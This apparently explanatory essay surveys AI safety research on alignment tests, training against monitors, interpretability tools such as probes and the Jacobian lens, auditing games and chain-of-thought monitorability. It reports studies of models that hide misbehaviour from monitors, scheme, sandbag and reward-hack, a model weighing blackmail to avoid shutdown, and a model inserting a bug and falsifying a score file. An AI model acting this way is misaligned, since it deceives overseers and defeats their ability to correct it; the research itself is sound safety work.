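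A developer can get this fivefold increase in the chance of alignment by running the test only at the end of training, discarding any AI that fails and starting again with another idea. MacDermott assumes that a tiny change to a misaligned model's weights is enough to make it pass. If the developer instead penalises failures during training, training will find that change and nearly every model will pass. The test will then add almost nothing, because the chance that the result is aligned will probably still be about 10%.

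Only 180 of the 1,000 AIs pass the final check, so the developer should expect to need five or six complete training runs to get one that does. The check also helps much less if aligned AIs are rarer and the check is less accurate. If only 1% of AIs are aligned, and aligned ones are just twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the chance of alignment to about 2%. A commenter added that the ideas on the list probably succeed or fail together. If alignment is hard and none of them work, trying again won't help. But extra tests help a lot if they are independent. A second test as good as MacDermott's would leave 81 aligned AIs and nine misaligned ones, so an AI that passed both would have a 90% chance of being aligned.

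Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that training a model against a monitor can lead it to hide its misbehaviour. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) cites other work in which a monitor's score fell while the behaviour continued.

Training against a monitor may still be worthwhile if it makes enough models genuinely better. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* calculates how much improvement is enough. A schemer is a misaligned model that hides its intentions. Let a be the probability that training produces an aligned model, w the probability of a schemer the monitor can catch, and s the probability of a schemer it can't. Training against the monitor removes the schemers it can catch. If training does nothing else, the probability of an undetectable schemer rises from s to s/(a + s).

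For example, if a is 60%, w is 30% and s is 10%, training raises the chance of an aligned model from 60% to 86%, but it also raises the chance of an undetectable schemer from 10% to 14%. To keep the chance of an undetectable schemer from rising, training has to improve the ratio of aligned models to undetectable schemers by a factor of at least 1 + w/a, which is 1.5 here. This factor grows with w, so the more often the monitor finds schemers across different training runs, the more careful developers should be about training against it, even though they have more examples to train on.

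AI safety researchers disagree about whether developers should train models against the monitors used to inspect their thinking. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, which reviews both sides, quotes Yudkowsky's warning that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wants developers to train only on a model's final output and never on how the model produced it. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replies that all training optimises for some imperfect measure of good behaviour. He sees no reason in principle to allow this for outputs but not for internals, and thinks the answer depends on facts that nobody knows yet. The review favours training on some measures and reserving others for evaluation.

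That compromise seems sensible, but it works only if the reserved measures have different blind spots from the ones used in training. Shah and colleagues give similar advice, since monitors are mainly meant to catch the failures that training left behind. They accept that developers may put some pressure on a monitor by choosing the model version that triggers it least often, but expect the effect to be minor. Keeping a detector out of training also takes more discipline than one might think, as Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues about several Claude models.

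The damage may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a customer-support model that researchers had trained to conceal product defects. When a product had a defect, the model denied it 55.6% of the time, and a monitor that read its chain of thought caught only 39.5% of those denials. After further training designed to make its reasoning easier to monitor, the model disclosed defects more often and the monitor caught a larger share of the remaining deception. However, the researchers already knew what the model was hiding, and the overseers of a real system would have to judge without that knowledge whether the training had worked.

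### Five conditions at 90% each

Suppose each of the five premises has a 90% chance of holding for some misaligned system. If the premises are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The 90% is made up, but the example shows that an argument can have about a 41% chance of failing even when each premise is likely to hold.

The premises aren't really independent, because several of them depend on the same facts. If a system is only slightly more capable than its overseers, it will probably leave a trace, the overseers will probably read that trace correctly, and training is less likely to make the system better at deceiving them. If the system is far more capable, all three become doubtful at once. Several premises also depend on how much time people have.

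This kind of dependence raises the chance that all five premises hold. Suppose 80% of systems are easy cases, in which each premise has a 98% chance of holding, and 20% are hard cases, in which each has a 58% chance. Each premise still holds 90% of the time overall, but all five now hold about 74% of the time, assuming they are independent within each group. If the premises always held or failed together, all five would hold 90% of the time.

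Some dependence between the premises makes it less likely that they all hold. Overseers who are quick to act on a trace may also be quick to train against it, which makes concealment more likely. In the worst case, where no two premises ever fail together, all five hold only half the time. The shared causes seem stronger than this effect, so 59% is probably too low if each premise holds 90% of the time overall. But 59% is exactly right if each 90% is the probability that a premise holds given that the earlier ones do.

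A higher average offers limited reassurance because nearly all of the improvement comes from the easy cases. In the hard cases, the chance that all five premises hold is under 7%, and a fast takeoff would probably produce more of them.

### Necessary, helpful or replaceable

jylin04 gives four reasons to value transparency. The first is that understanding how today's models work would help people forecast whether the same methods will lead to AGI, and when. The next is that transparency seems necessary for preventing misbehaviour that nobody designed into a system. Exact transparency would also give people a second chance before deployment. They could look at the weights of the paperclip AI, see that it had been learning about biological weapons, and decide not to let it run the factory. Finally, transparency would be useful even if advanced AI turned out to be safe by default, for example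 by making narrower systems safer to use.

The boldest of these claims is that transparency is necessary. jylin04 knew of only three ways to make sure that a model behaves well in situations unlike its training. The first is to search for inputs that make the model fail and train on those, but developers can't guarantee that they will find them all. The second is to prove that the model behaves acceptably on every possible input, but that requires describing every possible input, which seems hopeless for a system that acts in the wider world. The third is transparency. jylin04 admits that this isn't a proof and may just reflect a failure of imagination. The post also cites Hubinger's review of 11 proposals for building safe AI, all of which seemed to need either enough interpretability or myopia (an AI that doesn't plan far ahead). The review is weaker support than it first appears, because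 a proposal could rely on myopia instead of interpretability.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also has high hopes for interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. Developers can currently find jailbreaks, inputs that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, only by trial and error. He suggests that good enough interpretability might let them block all jailbreaks systematically.

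Shah and colleagues give transparency a smaller role. They have two main lines of defence against misalignment: training the model well, and limiting the damage with monitoring and access controls if that fails. Interpretability is an "enabler" that can strengthen both. They also describe four kinds of safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use:

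- inability: the system couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried
- control: people would notice harmful outputs and prevent the harm
- incentives: the training process gave the system the intended goals
- understanding: people have analysed the model well enough to certify that its outputs are safe

Only the last of these is about understanding the model's internals, and they consider it far out of reach. They rely on inability for current models, but warned in 2025 that this might soon stop working.

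Whether transparency is necessary depends partly on how broadly people define it. A control case doesn't require anyone to understand a neural network, but it does require people to see what the system is doing and recognise harm. If transparency includes access and prediction, some of it is close to necessary, though interpretability in particular is easier to do without.

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) likewise doesn't expect current research to produce a highly reliable way to check whether a superintelligence is safe, through interpretability or anything else. He still thinks interpretability is worth funding as one layer of defence among several. By December 2025 his team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and towards work that it could test on current models, as he explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

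*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* goes further and argues that people can probably achieve whatever they want from interpretability better without it. It makes this claim most strongly about deception, the problem that interpretability researchers most often hope to solve. On this view, people should rely on behavioural evidence, which others are more likely to believe, and on containing systems they don't trust. But this approach is weakest against the patient system that Ngo describes. Tests would find nothing wrong with that system, so people would have to rely on containment alone, and the good test results would put them under constant pressure to relax it.

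Another worry is that transparency research makes AI more capable, because someone who understands why a model works is better placed to build a stronger one. jylin04's first reason illustrates this, since knowledge that helps people forecast how far current methods will scale could also help developers scale them. A commenter on the post thought that transparency advances capabilities less than most other AI research, but gave no evidence. Amodei says companies avoid using AI in high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings because they can't fully set limits on its behaviour. If interpretability removed that obstacle, AI would spread into those settings.

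None of this shows that the research does more harm than good, but the kind of research matters. A method for detecting hidden goals probably wouldn't help developers much in building a stronger model, whereas a general theory of why training works might help them a lot. If that theory sped up a takeoff, overseers would have less time to use what they had learned from it.

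## Inspecting a model's internal computation

When a language model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", it has probably worked out that the animal is a spider, although the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues use this example in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 Anthropic paper about steps a model takes without writing them down. Researchers hope that the methods that can detect these steps will also detect unwritten plans to deceive people.

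### Four ways to study a hidden step

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To look for "spider", they collect activations from prompts that imply a spider without naming it and from prompts that imply other animals. Call the activations at one layer h, a list of thousands of numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

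p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here w is the list of the probe's weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts both until p is close to 1 for the spider prompts and close to 0 for the others. Suppose h had only two numbers, 2 and 1, and training had produced w = (1.5, −1) and b = −1. Then w · h + b = 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and the probe would give a 73% probability that the model is representing a spider. Gurnee and colleagues use an even simpler version for questions like this one. They average the activations over prompts that imply the same hidden concept, then subtract the average over all the concepts in the experiment.

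Probes need so little compute that developers can use them for live monitoring. But each probe detects only the concept it was trained to detect, and it may pick up information that the model encodes but doesn't use.

Researchers break a model's activations into parts to find concepts that nobody thought to look for. Single neurons don't work well as these parts. Amodei writes in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that most of the neurons his colleagues examined in language models responded to many unrelated words and concepts. This happens because of superposition, which means that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

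A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to undo this mixing. It converts h into a much longer list f, in which each number is the strength of one feature, and then tries to rebuild h from f:

f = ReLU(E h + e)

ĥ = D f + d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. E, e, D and d are what the autoencoder learns, and each column of D is the direction in the model's activations that belongs to one feature. In the standard version, training minimises

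‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

while keeping the columns of D at a fixed length. The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second term charges a price, set by λ, for every active feature, so the autoencoder learns to describe each activation with only a few of them. Without that price, it could rebuild h well without separating the concepts. For the spider question, a good result might be three units of a "spider" feature, two of "legs" and one of "web". The autoencoder doesn't supply these names. A person or another AI system has to infer them from the texts that activate each feature most strongly.

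Gurnee and colleagues use a different method, the Jacobian lens, which ties each direction to a token in the model's vocabulary. They measure how a small change in the activations at one layer would change the activations at the final layer, both at the same point in the text and at later points. Averaging this over 1,000 texts gives a matrix J for that layer. The readout is

lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J h))

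where U is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top of the resulting list contains the words that h would, on average, dispose the model to write now or later. For the web-spinning question, "spider" appears in the list at the model's middle layers.

Finding "spider" doesn't show that it led to "8". To trace which features cause which, researchers estimate how much each feature contributes to a later feature or to the score of a possible answer. If s is that score, the contribution of feature i is approximately

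fᵢ × ∂s/∂fᵢ

If "spider" has a strength of 3, and each extra unit would raise the score of "8" by 0.5, its estimated contribution is 1.5. This is only approximate, because a derivative describes the effect of a tiny change and removing a feature completely is a large change. Researchers can combine many such estimates into an attribution graph, a diagram of what influenced what. In the spider example, they would expect arrows from "spins webs" to "spider", and from "spider" and "legs" to "8". Amodei describes a similar chain for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, where a "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", which combines with "capital" to activate "Austin".

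The most direct test is to change the feature and see whether the answer changes as predicted. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the activation lay along the "spider" direction and how much along "ant", swapped the two amounts and left everything else alone:

h′ = h + V(c′ − c)

V contains the two directions, c contains the original amounts, and c′ contains the same amounts swapped. The model's answer changed from "8" to "6", the number of legs on an ant.

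They repeated this on 50 questions that each depended on an unstated intermediate fact. The swap produced the predicted answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The models seem to have used the intermediate fact before they computed the answer, because swapping the fact worked about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer did. This makes it less likely that the "spider" direction already contained a little of "8" and that the swap changed the answer directly. When the swap failed, the model may have reached the answer in another way, or it may represent the fact in a form that doesn't match the lens's direction for that word.

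### Auditing games

Researchers usually score each tool on its own task. They test a probe on activations it wasn't trained on and count its hits and false alarms. They score a sparse autoencoder on how accurately it rebuilds the activations and how few features it uses, and an intervention on how often it has the predicted effect. None of these scores measures whether the tool would help somebody find a dangerous flaw. An autoencoder could rebuild activations almost perfectly and still leave out the feature that would have revealed the flaw.

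An auditing game tests this more directly. One group plants a flaw in a model, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes an early version. One researcher might, for example, alter an image classifier so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher then tries to identify the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the classifier's mistakes. Olah hoped that people who could do this reliably would also be better at catching misalignment.

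Amodei reports a later game at Anthropic, in which a "red team" planted an alignment problem in a model and several "blue teams" investigated it. More than one team found the problem, and some of the successful ones made good use of interpretability tools. This was encouraging, but the game didn't measure how much worse those teams would have done if they had only questioned the model.

Marks and colleagues (2025) built a model that believed the systems scoring its answers had certain biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. It catered to those biases and concealed that it was doing so. Some of the investigators who studied it had black-box access, so they could only send the model text and read its replies. Others had white-box access, which also let them examine its internals.

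*AuditBench* (2026) compares tools more systematically. Its investigator, an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, tries to identify the behaviour that researchers planted in a target model. It investigates each target 16 times with each set of tools, since a single success might be luck. One of the black-box tools, Petri, turns short instructions into long conversations designed to draw out unusual behaviour. The white-box tools read the target's activations or alter them to steer it towards revealing hidden behaviour. Because the investigator stays the same, a difference in its success rate can be attributed to the tools. However, the result also depends on the investigator, since a weak one may fail to understand good evidence.

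*Would this change your answer?* (2026) also measures uplift, meaning how much better an AI agent does with a tool than without it, but its agent predicts a model's behaviour instead of naming a planted flaw. The paper warns that the usual games rely on narrow training to plant the flaw, that results can vary a lot with how that training is done, and that nobody knows whether the uplift carries over to behaviour that arises naturally. This last problem seems to me the main weakness of testing tools on planted flaws, because a flaw added in a short burst of training may leave a much clearer trace than one that develops over months.

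Gurnee and colleagues tried the Jacobian lens on the model that Marks and colleagues had built. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 readouts even for prompts like "What is 17 times 23?", and never appeared for a comparison model without the hidden objective. But the researchers counted those two words because they already knew what the objective was. An investigator who didn't know would have had to notice them in a list mostly of words like "assistant" and "chat".

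Another model examined with the lens had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When it began to answer ordinary programming requests, the lens showed words like "fake", "secretly" and "trick". These words became less common after safety training but didn't disappear, and some of the misbehaviour also remained. On prompts unrelated to programming, the lens showed no sign of a problem, so an inspector who tried only those would have found nothing. The words also appeared earlier, when the model had trained on documents describing how to cheat but had not yet been through the reinforcement learning that taught it to do so. They could therefore give useful early warning of cheating, or raise a false alarm about a model that has only trained on descriptions of it.

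In another test, an AI investigator judged 18 claims about what Claude Opus 4.6 was computing in six transcripts. It did slightly better overall with the Jacobian lens than with a sparse autoencoder. On four of the six transcripts, it did about as well with the lens as with a natural-language autoencoder, a more resource-intensive tool that describes activations in sentences. On a transcript where the model gave an even number after a user asked for an odd one, the investigator scored 4.5 out of 10 with the lens and 10 with the natural-language autoencoder. The answer key came from earlier findings with that same autoencoder, which gave it an advantage. All three versions of the investigator had one of these tools, so the test doesn't show how much any tool adds to reading the transcript alone.

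### What inspection has shown about recent models

Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of a model's activations that the lens can express in a few words, typically up to 25. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the activations, but has a large effect on what the model can report and reason about. They compare it to the "global workspace" from a neuroscience theory, which holds that the brain makes a small selection of information available to many processes at once while most of its work stays unconscious. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), illustrates this unconscious work with the brain circuits that adjust a reader's posture. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.

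One experiment shows both the power of the lens and its main limitation. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The information that guided its writing was evidently stored somewhere the swap hadn't reached. A well-practised harmful habit might work the same way, and the researchers accept that the lens could miss it.

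The lens revealed more in a test where Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens's readouts included "leverage", "threat" and "survival". They also included "fake" and "fictional", which suggests the model had recognised the situation as a test. It did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. The researchers then removed the directions for words like "fake", "scenario" and "simulation" from the model's activations, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). The share of runs in which it wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%.

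Part of the model's good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on recognising the test, which a behavioural test can't show by itself. In most of the altered runs, though, the model still refused on ethical grounds. Removing so many directions may also have disturbed other parts of its reasoning, so 7% isn't a reliable estimate of how often it would attempt blackmail in a real situation.

Internal evidence can also help distinguish a lie from an honest mistake. In one transcript from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in some software, inserted one itself and presented it as a discovery. The lens showed "fake" as the model decided to add the bug, before it had written any word related to deception. In another transcript, the model edited a file containing its performance score instead of improving the system, and the lens showed "manipulation" as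 it typed the false numbers. A reader of the log would have seen both edits, but the readouts are evidence that the model represented them as deceptive at the time.

A word like "fraud" in the readout can mean that the model is planning a deception or that it has spotted one. When an auditor gave Opus 4.5 invented search results about Anthropic, "fake" and "fraud" appeared in its J-space because it had correctly recognised that the results were fake. The lens lists words without the relations between them, so a reader has to work out from the context which meaning applies.

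Readings of a model's internal computation can be useful even if some are wrong. Gurnee and colleagues built a score for test awareness from the words "fictional" and "simulation", and compared it with the natural-language autoencoder on transcripts from audits of Opus 4.6. The autoencoder had flagged 198 of roughly 94,000 positions as showing unspoken awareness of a test. A flagged position had about an 85% chance of scoring higher than an unflagged one. This measures only how well the two tools agree, and either could be wrong. The score would also be a poor basis for judging a particular case. If a hypothetical threshold caught 80% of the flagged positions and 20% of the others, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct. But when researchers rewrote test prompts to look more like real use, the average score fell on all 11 sets of tests, clearly on eight. Developers could use average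 scores in this way to make their tests more realistic.

Developers can also use the lens to check whether training has worked as intended. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write about ethical principles whenever someone interrupted its work and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it. On a test of whether it would admit to having invented a software bug, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words like "honestly" and "ethical" became more common in its J-space, and removing them raised the score to 0.22. On a second test of deception, removing such words reversed only part of the improvement. This kind of training also makes the presence of "honestly" in the J-space less useful as independent evidence of good intentions, since developers have effectively trained the model to represent it.

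Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call the isolation of the J-space an important step for interpretability but note many differences from the brain. The same collection includes a commentary by Nanda, who independently replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. The replication matters because the original experiments were mostly on Anthropic's own models. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, questions how new the work is, noting that Anthropic had already traced hidden reasoning and the planning of rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The more important advance may be that the method needs little computation. Once researchers have computed the matrices for a model, each readout takes a single matrix multiplication per layer.

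### The race with capabilities

Amodei wants interpretability to work like an MRI scan for AI, with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. In his essay, he said Anthropic's goal was interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He described a race because he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

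His own estimates suggest that interpretability could easily come too late. He would bet strongly on a reliable scan within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035, but that is several years after his earliest date for the AI it is supposed to examine. He supports export controls on chips partly for this reason. He argues that if democracies had a lead of a year or two, they could use some of that time to get interpretability ready.

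As of October 2026, the published evidence doesn't show that Anthropic has met the 2027 goal. Gurnee and colleagues recommend the lens as one auditing tool among several, but they decline to claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient or that every sophisticated plan would appear there. The newest model they tested, Opus 4.6, is older than the leading models of October 2026. The goal as worded is also hard to test, because nobody has a complete list of a model's problems to check whether a tool finds most of them.

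Olah has long been more optimistic than most AI safety researchers about how far people can understand neural networks. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, he thought that with enough effort people could translate a network into something like readable computer code. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, but it would be faithful to the network. He had noticed that stronger image classifiers often had clearer concepts than weaker ones. He guessed that this trend would continue until roughly human-level ability, after which the concepts would become increasingly alien.

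Olah saw benefits beyond catching flaws before release. Developers who understood why their models worked could design them deliberately instead of by trial and error. People could also use a model as a "microscope", reading what it had learned about the world without letting it act, though he doubted that this could compete with AI agents. Hubinger cautioned that the case for auditing holds only if the model is not actively trying to deceive the tools.

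Nanda values interpretability as one layer of defence among several, and expects a partial understanding of models to help with testing, monitoring and investigating incidents, but not to prove that a model isn't deceptive. This is largely compatible with Amodei's goal, because a scan that found most problems would still miss some. They disagree in practice about how much people should rely on a clean scan, and Nanda's caution fits the evidence better.

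### Finding a flaw and ruling one out

An investigator needs only one convincing example to show that a model has a flaw. They can find a suspicious feature, alter it to see whether the behaviour changes, and look for a situation where the unaltered model misbehaves. If the evidence holds up, they don't need to understand much of the rest of the model.

Showing that a model has no serious flaw would require what Hubinger calls worst-case transparency, which covers the whole model, and current tools fall well short of that. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, which would put the share found at about 3% or less. The Jacobian lens gives mostly unreadable results in the first third of a model's layers, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing for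 the lens to read or the lens can't read what they contain.

The value of a clean result also depends on whether a tool that finds planted flaws in auditing games can find natural ones too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of models have a serious hidden flaw, and that a tool finds 80% of planted flaws and never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers the chance of a serious flaw from 20% to about 5% if the tool is equally good at finding natural flaws, but only to about 17% if it finds just 20% of them. Developers could begin to estimate how well a tool finds natural flaws by keeping models whose serious flaws were discovered only after release, and testing whether investigators who hadn't heard about those flaws could have found them before release.

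## Measuring how much a model's written reasoning reveals

People can read a reasoning model's chain of thought without a probe or an autoencoder, and developers can have other AI models read far more of it than people could. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this a unique but fragile opportunity for AI safety. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations, asked developers to measure how much the text reveals and to publish the results with each new model, which OpenAI now does.

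### Why models write down their reasoning

A model may write out its reasoning because it can't do the task otherwise, which Korbak and colleagues call necessity. It may also write out reasoning that it could have done silently, which they call propensity.

The necessity of writing out reasoning comes from the design of the Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. To produce one token, a Transformer passes information upwards through a fixed number of layers. A result from an upper layer can get back to the lower layers only if the model writes it down as text and then reads it. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has 100 layers, each able to do one step of reasoning, and that a problem takes 1,000 steps, each of which depends on the last. One pass through the network covers 100 steps, so the model has to write down an intermediate result at least nine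 times, using its chain of thought as working memory.

This argument guarantees only that some of the reasoning passes through the text. A model could in principle use words with private meanings. Korbak and colleagues expect people to be able to follow the text by default, because models learn to write from human language and tend to use it as people do. Even then, the text could contain all the working for a task and leave out the model's motive.

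A model's propensity to write out its reasoning when it doesn't need to is less dependable. Models that exploit a flaw in their scoring, or obey a malicious instruction on a website, often write that they are doing so, with phrases like "Let's hack". Nobody knows how much of this writing the task required. A model can't stop writing out its reasoning if it needs that reasoning to carry out a harmful act, but otherwise it is writing only out of habit, which the next round of training could change.

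It therefore matters whether the worst harms require long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many of them do, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as sabotage. They also warn that some dangerous actions will need little thought, particularly once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks. For example, an AI that already controls a power grid might be able to cause serious harm with a single command.

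### The hint experiments

Researchers first tried to measure faithfulness. Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Chen and colleagues in 2025 had models answer multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor has chosen D. If a model switches to D when given the hint, the hint probably changed its answer, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. Korbak and colleagues cite both papers as evidence that a chain of thought is an incomplete record of a model's reasoning.

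These experiments are weaker evidence about whether a model's written reasoning would reveal dangerous plans. A model needs no working memory to copy a professor's answer, so leaving out the hint shows only that it doesn't tend to mention such things. The experiments don't test whether the same model could carry out a complicated plan without writing about it, and it might be unable to.

A monitor also doesn't need a chain of thought to be completely faithful. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. The chain of thought omits a step, but any monitor that knows 2 × 2 = 4 can follow it. The researchers therefore prefer to measure monitorability, which requires the text to contain the relevant information and the monitor to understand it. A monitor that can't read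 French, for example, couldn't use reasoning written in French, even if that reasoning were perfectly faithful.

### OpenAI's monitorability tests

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced a suite of 13 evaluations in 24 environments. They are of three kinds:

- Intervention: researchers change one thing in the prompt, such as adding a patient's own diagnosis to a set of medical records. If this changes the model's answer, the monitor should find evidence of its influence.
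- Process: experts list the known ways to solve a problem whose answer is hard to guess. If the model answers correctly, the monitor should be able to find one of those methods in its reasoning.
- Outcome-property: researchers choose a task where they can establish independently what the model did. For example, if a programming task is impossible but the model's code passes the tests, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should flag it.

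The suite scores a monitor with g-mean², which is the square of the geometric mean of two rates:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The true positive rate (TPR) is how often the monitor flags cases that have the property, and the true negative rate (TNR) is how often it doesn't flag cases that lack it. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 95% of honest work scores 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. A monitor that flags everything catches all the cheating but clears no honest work, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0. A monitor that flags cases by coin flip scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

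Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because models misbehave at different rates. If a model cheats in 2% of its runs, a monitor that never flags anything is right 98% of the time, but its g-mean² is 0. However, an operator can't work out from g-mean² alone how many alarms will be false, because that depends on how rare misbehaviour is. G-mean² also gives missed cheating and false alarms equal weight. A monitor that misses 5% of the cheating and wrongly flags 10% of honest work scores 0.855, the same as one with those rates reversed, though it would be the better choice where a single missed case could be disastrous.

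The intervention tests need a different TPR, because nobody can tell which individual answers the change caused. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, explain this with a hint. Suppose that a model without the hint guesses among four options, so it picks D 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the professor 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it picks D in

0.80 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.85

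of its runs. The hint caused 0.80 of this 0.85, or about 94% of the D answers. But researchers see only that the rate rose from 25% to 85%. All they can conclude is that the hint caused at least 0.60 of the 0.85, or about 71% of the D answers. They therefore give full marks for detection to any monitor that flags at least 71% of them. In this example, a monitor could miss a quarter of the answers that the hint caused and still get full marks. The gap is smaller when the model rarely gives the hinted answer by chance, so Guan and colleagues recommend designing the tests that way.

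The process tests have no clear negatives, because a model can use a valid method and still get the wrong answer through an arithmetic error. The suite sets the true negative rate to 1 for these tests, so a monitor could get a perfect score by always reporting a valid method. Guan and colleagues check for this separately, using examples they wrote by hand in which the method is missing.

A score can also fall because of statistical noise. During one large training run, the measured monitorability of sandbagging dropped because the model had largely stopped sandbagging, and the suite was counting chance variation in its answers as sandbagging that the monitor had missed. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the samples for each question to decide whether the intervention had a real effect, and score the monitor on the other 40%. With this correction, too few valid questions remained late in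 the run to report a score.

### Reading the reasoning or watching the actions

In the original tests, GPT-5 Thinking did much better as a monitor when it saw only the monitored model's chain of thought than when it saw only the model's actions and final answers, and it generally did best when it saw everything. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. All the monitors were OpenAI models, however, so they may have been unusually good at understanding other OpenAI models.

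The exceptions fit the distinction between necessity and propensity. One environment gives the model broken tools and checks whether it admits that it couldn't do the task. Lying about this takes no elaborate reasoning, and Guan and colleagues found dishonest answers whose reasoning showed no sign of the lie. Monitorability was also very low in an environment that asks the model who was in the wrong in a real-life dispute and checks whether its judgment is biased toward agreeing with the user.

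Developers can replace a large model that thinks briefly with a smaller one that thinks for longer, which can make the reasoning easier to monitor. This slightly reduces ability and requires a larger increase in computing power, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". Developers can also get more information by asking follow-up questions, such as whether the model did anything sketchy. This helped most when the monitor could read the model's reasoning about the question, which was more informative than its reply to the user.

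OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, using Sol as the monitor. Astra was harder to monitor from its reasoning at most reasoning lengths, and generally also when the monitor saw both reasoning and actions, but it was easier to monitor from its actions and answers alone. Most of the decline in the reasoning scores came from Astra's shorter, less informative chains of thought, and the gap narrowed when it wrote more.

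In the environment that included the patient's own diagnosis, the gap remained even when the reasoning was the same length. Adding the diagnosis changed Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that appeared unrelated to the diagnosis. The hint experiments looked for much the same failure. Oddly, Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, which improved Astra's score for monitors that saw only actions and answers. OpenAI attributes some of Astra's other gains on that measure to the monitor's mistakes about the older model.

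OpenAI also tested what happens when a model tries to avoid detection, and found that monitoring reasoning alone has become less reliable, while monitors that also see actions hold up better. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to check a model's alignment beyond reading its chain of thought.

The necessity argument has held up better. OpenAI gave Astra maths problems that normally take it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and told it to work on them secretly during a programming task. A monitor that saw the full record and was looking for irrelevant maths always detected the work. This is good evidence that Astra can't hide long mathematical reasoning from such a monitor. But a real overseer wouldn't know in advance what kind of hidden work to look for.

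Overseers outside the company may have much less reasoning to read. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found Astra's raw reasoning more compressed than earlier models' but still generally understandable. But it received only summaries of the reasoning through the interface for users, and up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks.

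### Whether models can control what they write

Chain-of-thought controllability is how well a model can change the form or content of its reasoning when told to. A model that can't write its reasoning in lowercase on request probably can't disguise it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes a benchmark called CoT-Control. It has over 13,000 tasks, each of which combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain keywords or adding a particular word to every sentence. A model's score is the share of its chains of thought that comply.

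OpenAI tested 13 models in early 2026, and their scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often noticed in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. Larger models scored somewhat higher, but scores fell with longer reasoning and with more reinforcement learning, which cut one small model's score more than tenfold. Telling models that they were being monitored raised their scores only slightly. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at that time, but didn't know why it was so low or whether it would stay low.

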